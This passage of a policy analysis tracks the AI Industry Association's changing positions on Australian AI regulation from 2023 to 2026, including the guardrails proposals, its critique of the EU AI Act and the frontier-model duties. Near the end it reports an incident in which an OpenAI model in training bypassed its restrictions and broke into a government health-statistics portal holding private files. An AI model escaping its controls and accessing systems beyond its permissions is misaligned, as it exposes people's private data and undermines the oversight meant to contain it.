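The frontier-model commitment shows a change between June and January more clearly, and it matches the Gradient Institute's complaint. The cause is still uncertain, because the Bletchley summit had made frontier models a diplomatic priority in the meantime. The AIIA's public statements of 2023 do not suggest that it had asked for special obligations on developers of these models.

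The voluntary AI Safety Standard is the most plausible case of AIIA influence. According to GovTech Review, the association had asked for more guidelines on adopting AI at a roundtable on generative AI that Husic hosted before June 2023. It also sat on an advisory council of the National AI Centre, which later developed the standard, so it had a chance to make its case directly to both the minister and the centre. But other businesses had also asked for practical guidance, and the roundtable took place before the AIIA's June statement, so any influence there came from access to the minister and not from a written submission.

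The expert group the government set up was closer to the temporary or ongoing body of experts that the Tech Council had asked for than to the authority in the AIIA and KPMG's report. The AIIA nevertheless became "an active participant" in the group, according to a later AIIA statement (2024), and so helped to develop the guardrails that the government had left undecided in January.

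## How both positions moved from 2024 to 2026

The AIIA made its next detailed statement on 17 May 2024, in a submission to a Senate select committee that had begun an inquiry into the adoption of AI in March. The AIIA supported regulation that would encourage innovation, prevent harm and punish crime, but its priority was rapid adoption and investment. It cited a 2022 IBM index that ranked Australia second last of thirteen countries for deploying and exploring AI.

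The association blamed much of the pressure for regulation on "technophobia". According to its own research, a national broadcaster had published four fear-based stories about AI that year for every story about its benefits. The association didn't explain how it had sorted the stories, and a frightening story can be accurate. It also admitted that badly run government projects had damaged the public's view of AI and automated decisions, which seems a better explanation for the pressure.

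### Guardrails tied to standards

The AIIA supported in principle the testing, transparency and accountability guardrails that the government had raised in January. Its support depended on the guardrails referring directly to both ISO standards (international technical standards that companies already use) and impact assessments by the AI's developer. This was a clear move from 2023, when Bush favoured self-applied frameworks for many uses.

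Standards spare exporters repeated tests, and they are easier to change than laws because a technical committee can revise them without waiting for Parliament. But the main ISO standard for AI, ISO 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so the vendor of the CV-screening tool could follow a sound management process and still sell biased software, unless that process included a test for bias.

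The AIIA also recommended co-regulation, citing as an example AI Verify, a software toolkit that the Singapore government developed with companies including Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank. AI Verify runs standardised tests on an AI system and recommends changes. It shows that government and industry can build a test together, but Singapore relies on what the AIIA called "soft law". The AIIA wanted a framework that was "adaptable yet enforceable", and a voluntary toolkit does not provide enforcement.

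The AIIA wanted a narrow definition of high-risk uses. It gave two examples: safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, and AI for recruitment and targeted job advertisements. Both closely match entries in the European Union's AI Act, which the submission opposed.

The AIIA preferred the approaches of the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore because they share Australia's common-law tradition and focus on innovation. But by September 2024 a new British government had announced that it would introduce an AI bill, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the AIIA had endorsed.

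### The case against the EU AI Act

The AIIA argued that the European law fitted poorly with existing sector-specific rules and was too prescriptive to keep up with the technology. It gave two technical examples.

The first was the definition of AI. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The AIIA, following the law professor Philipp Hacker, objected that this describes ordinary software. Even Excel's auto-sum function has an objective (adding), an input (the cells) and an output that can influence a decision.

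The auto-sum example fails because auto-sum does not "infer" how to produce a total; a programmer has already programmed it to add. The AIIA acknowledged in May that the Act's explanatory text aims to exclude such functions, yet it used the example again in October. It had a better case on statistical models and elaborate rule-based systems. For example, a lender may derive a credit-scoring formula from data that is simple enough to print on one page, and it is not obvious whether that formula counts as AI.

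The definition only determines whether the Act can apply. Most duties depend on what a system is for, so a spreadsheet that totals invoices would not become high-risk even if it counted as AI. As with Robodebt, the problem with a narrow definition is that it could exclude a CV tool that only matches a recruiter's keywords.

The AIIA's other example was the threshold for the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The AIIA described this as 10^25 operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but the Act counts the total used in training. The fastest publicly ranked supercomputer of 2024 performed roughly 10^18 operations per second, so no model would have met a threshold based on that speed.

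A common estimate of the total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the data raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

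The AIIA's objection still holds despite its mistake about the units. The larger total does not make the second model twice as dangerous, and a much smaller model can still discriminate or invent facts. But European legislators used computing power as a rough proxy for capability, partly because a developer can calculate it before release. The threshold is also only one part of the Act, under which a recruitment system is high-risk regardless of the size of the model behind it.

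The AIIA also predicted that the threshold would become obsolete, either because many models would pass it or because developers would find ways to build powerful models with less computing. The second possibility is more serious, because a model below the threshold could then be as capable as those the legislators had in mind. This is a good reason to review the threshold often and to use other indicators too. But it hardly favours the American approach of the time, since the executive order also used a computing threshold, of 10^26 operations, to decide which developers had to report to the government.

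The association also complained about the EU's product liability reforms. Under the reforms, a court could presume that a product was defective, or that the defect had caused the damage, if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. The AIIA cited the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which thought this amounted to reversing the burden of proof, and warned that it would lead to more lawsuits. That is plausible, but somebody has to bear the cost when a system is too complex to explain, and the producer usually has better access to the evidence than the injured person.

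### The guardrails proposal of September 2024

In September 2024 the government published detailed proposals for mandatory guardrails, together with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard it had promised in January. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave respondents four weeks, until 4 October, to comment on the proposals.

The department's proposals paper concluded that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and proposed ten guardrails for high-risk settings. Organisations would have to set up accountability and risk management processes, control the quality of their data, test their systems and monitor them after release, and make human intervention possible. They would also have to tell people when AI was involved, let affected people challenge the results, share information with others in the supply chain, keep records and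 undergo conformity assessments, which check that a system meets the rules.

A single high-risk category replaced the three tiers of the 2023 draft. To decide whether a use was high-risk, an organisation would consider the risks to human rights, health and safety, a person's legal position, groups, and the wider economy and society. It would then consider how severe and extensive the effects could be. The CV tool would probably have counted as high-risk, because it can affect a person's right to equal treatment.

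The department also proposed a second category for advanced general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. It asked whether the guardrails should apply to all such models, and whether to identify the risky ones by a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, a scientific panel's advice or other means. It was considering the measure that the AIIA had criticised in May.

The government had three options for making the guardrails compulsory. It could add them to existing laws one sector at a time (Option 1), pass a framework law and amend existing acts to fit it (Option 2), or pass an AI act for the whole economy (Option 3).

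In a release dated 5 September, the AIIA welcomed the proposals and asked the government to enact the guardrails "as quickly as possible", preferably before the next election, which was due by May 2025. Bush said this would give industry "confidence and certainty". The association was also pleased with what it called a clear definition of high-risk settings.

The AIIA said it had actively participated in the temporary expert group that advised on the proposals, which, if true, gave it reason to be positive. The department described the group by its members' skills in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values rather than by their organisations, so the description doesn't confirm the AIIA's claim or show whether it was a member or contributed in some other way.

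### What the AIIA wanted changed

The association was much more critical a month later. AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) called the principles for defining high risk "too ambiguous" and warned against a rush into legislation. This is consistent with the September release if the AIIA wanted an early law with narrow duties. But it also asked the department to map the supply chain, simulate the proposals and run an industry sandbox, and the government could hardly have finished all that before an election.

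The AIIA's complaint about ambiguity had some merit. It asked whether a use was high-risk if it met one of the principles or only if it met several. The department had written that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole", without saying how much weight to give each one.

The AIIA proposed a short, regularly reviewed list of high-risk uses and a test of "imminent harm". It wanted the definition to emphasise the principle on health and safety. The test works for a faulty control system at a gas plant but badly for the CV tool, because a rejected applicant is in no immediate danger. The submission also said the list should cover clear risks to human rights and privacy, but these often do not involve imminent harm either.

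In May the AIIA named recruitment as a high-risk use. The four examples it accepted in October were the manipulation of vulnerable people, social scoring that denies access to services, predictive policing based only on profiling, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. The EU Act bans practices similar to all four. A list based on such extreme cases would probably leave out most of the software AIIA members sell, including hiring tools.

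The AIIA also opposed treating every general-purpose model as high-risk, since many run simple customer-service chatbots. That objection is reasonable for small models, but the department had been most concerned about the most capable ones. The AIIA suggested a "whitelist" of beneficial uses, such as cybersecurity. That exemption would need careful limits, because attackers can use the same software as defenders to find weaknesses.

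The AIIA did not want the law to require third-party AI audits. It argued that there were no agreed professional standards for AI auditors and no body to enforce them, so companies with the capacity should be able to show compliance through their own processes. In May it had advised businesses to audit their algorithms routinely with "independent external auditors". That advice is compatible with opposing a legal duty, since it was voluntary. Still, the shortage of auditors is a better argument for phasing in a requirement than for leaving it out, because few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire them.

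The AIIA made a similar argument about training data. It objected that disclosing data sources would reveal trade secrets, and that customers cannot tell from a model's training data how well it will perform. It argued that testing the outputs would be more useful. This is largely right for the CV tool, since an employer would learn more from the paired-CV check than from a description of the data. Training data is still useful for finding out why a test has failed.

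The AIIA showed that the proposed definitions of "developer" and "deployer" overlapped. A developer might be someone who adapts or combines models, and a deployer might be anyone who uses a system to provide a service. An employer whose hiring decisions helped retrain the CV tool could be both. The AIIA preferred to settle responsibilities through contracts in the short term and develop a principle of shared responsibility later. Contracts are flexible, but a ten-person vendor has little power to negotiate with the company that supplies its language model.

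On the form of the law, the AIIA supported a narrow version of Option 2, with principles in the framework and the detail in standards. It opposed Option 3, a European-style statute, as heavy-handed. It also asked for an effective regulatory body, lighter duties for small firms at first, and public money or tax relief to help them comply. It wanted Australian assessments to work with those of other jurisdictions, including the EU, so that Australian companies would not have to repeat the same tests for European customers.

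### The National AI Plan

The Senate committee disagreed with the AIIA about the form of the law. In November 2024 it recommended dedicated legislation for the whole economy, in line with Option 3. The government adopted neither view. It had not legislated the guardrails when it won the May 2025 election, and its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, left them out.

The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, based its approach to AI risks on "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Regulators would remain responsible for harms in their own sectors. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* concluded that the government would not introduce a standalone AI act or mandate the guardrails it had proposed in 2024. This reversed the department's position from fifteen months earlier, when it had found the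 regulatory system unfit for purpose.

The government created an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test advanced systems and to advise ministers and regulators. In its reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) put the institute's funding at $29.8 million over four years and said the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute could therefore find a fault in a model but not order the developer to fix it. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the government had also scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. They described the official safety plan as not much more than "a single dot point".

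The plan gave the AIIA some of what it had wanted, since there would be no European-style act and the government would rely mainly on existing law. But the association had also asked for guardrails quickly because it believed they would give businesses and consumers confidence. The government did less on guardrails than the association had publicly supported.

The plan and related programmes were closer to the AIIA's requests on AI capability. The government promised an "AI Accelerator", with funding rounds in 2026 and 2027 for partnerships between businesses and researchers, and offered one million fully subsidised places on a short online course. In July 2025 it had launched GovAI, a secure platform for public servants to develop AI skills. In its May 2024 submission, the AIIA had asked for a more demanding programme for officials, a training academy that anyone seeking a senior executive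 post would have to complete by 2027.

### The change of direction in 2026

The government changed course again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI" that he expected to become law early in 2027. The prime minister's *AI in Australia's interests* mostly covers large data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supplies and use water efficiently, and artists' control over the use of their work in AI training. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the work. SBS described the announcement as a shift away from light-touch regulation.

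Five days later, ministers set out the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which include a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety and address potential harm proactively. They also planned further privacy reform, a review of consumer law and a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. According to the law firm Maddocks, the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, had already said that the government was separating everyday harms from the new risks of frontier systems.

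The frontier risks became more urgent after an OpenAI model in training bypassed its restrictions in June and broke into a government portal for health statistics, including a section that held private files. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports.

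On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory duties for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security during development and deployment, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties and would work with the AI Safety Institute, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

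These duties are narrower and stricter than the 2024 guardrails. They cover developers of the most advanced models, regardless of how customers use them, whereas the guardrails would also have covered ordinary companies with high-risk uses. *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the government's working definition of a frontier company as a developer of the most technologically advanced models. That definition avoids the AIIA's objection to a fixed computing threshold, but Parliament or the regulator will still need a way to decide which models qualify.

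The AIIA's view of the new duties is uncertain because any response it made to the National AI Plan or the November announcement is hard to find. It opposed compulsory third-party audits in 2024 because Australia lacked qualified auditors. That argument is now weaker for frontier models, since the AI Safety Institute has begun to test them. The AIIA had also asked for an effective regulatory body that would balance consumer safety with innovation.

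The AIIA's 2026 advice to the state government of South Australia, *An Artificial Intelligence (AI) strategy for the South Australian government*, concentrated on adoption. Most of its thirteen recommendations were about skills, infrastructure, procurement and industry growth. The AIIA wanted faster tenders for AI projects, simpler paperwork for small suppliers, and training for public servants who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). It also recommended a trusted governance framework and a review of the strategy at least yearly. It suggested that the state seek "privileged access" to new platforms through partnerships with leading model providers. This could bring useful technology early, but it could also make the state dependent on companies whose products it has to assess.

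By early December 2026 the frontier duties were still a proposal. In *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, the Australian Council of Trade Unions said it expected them to form part of the AI Standards legislation, but the government had set no date for introducing them. They would change little for the vendor of the CV tool unless its language model supplier counted as a frontier developer.

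A smaller reform matters more to the employers who use the tool. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. The AIIA had welcomed this kind of change in its May 2024 submission. A rejected applicant who reads the policy may learn that software contributed to the decision, but neither the vendor nor the employer has to test the software for bias before using it.
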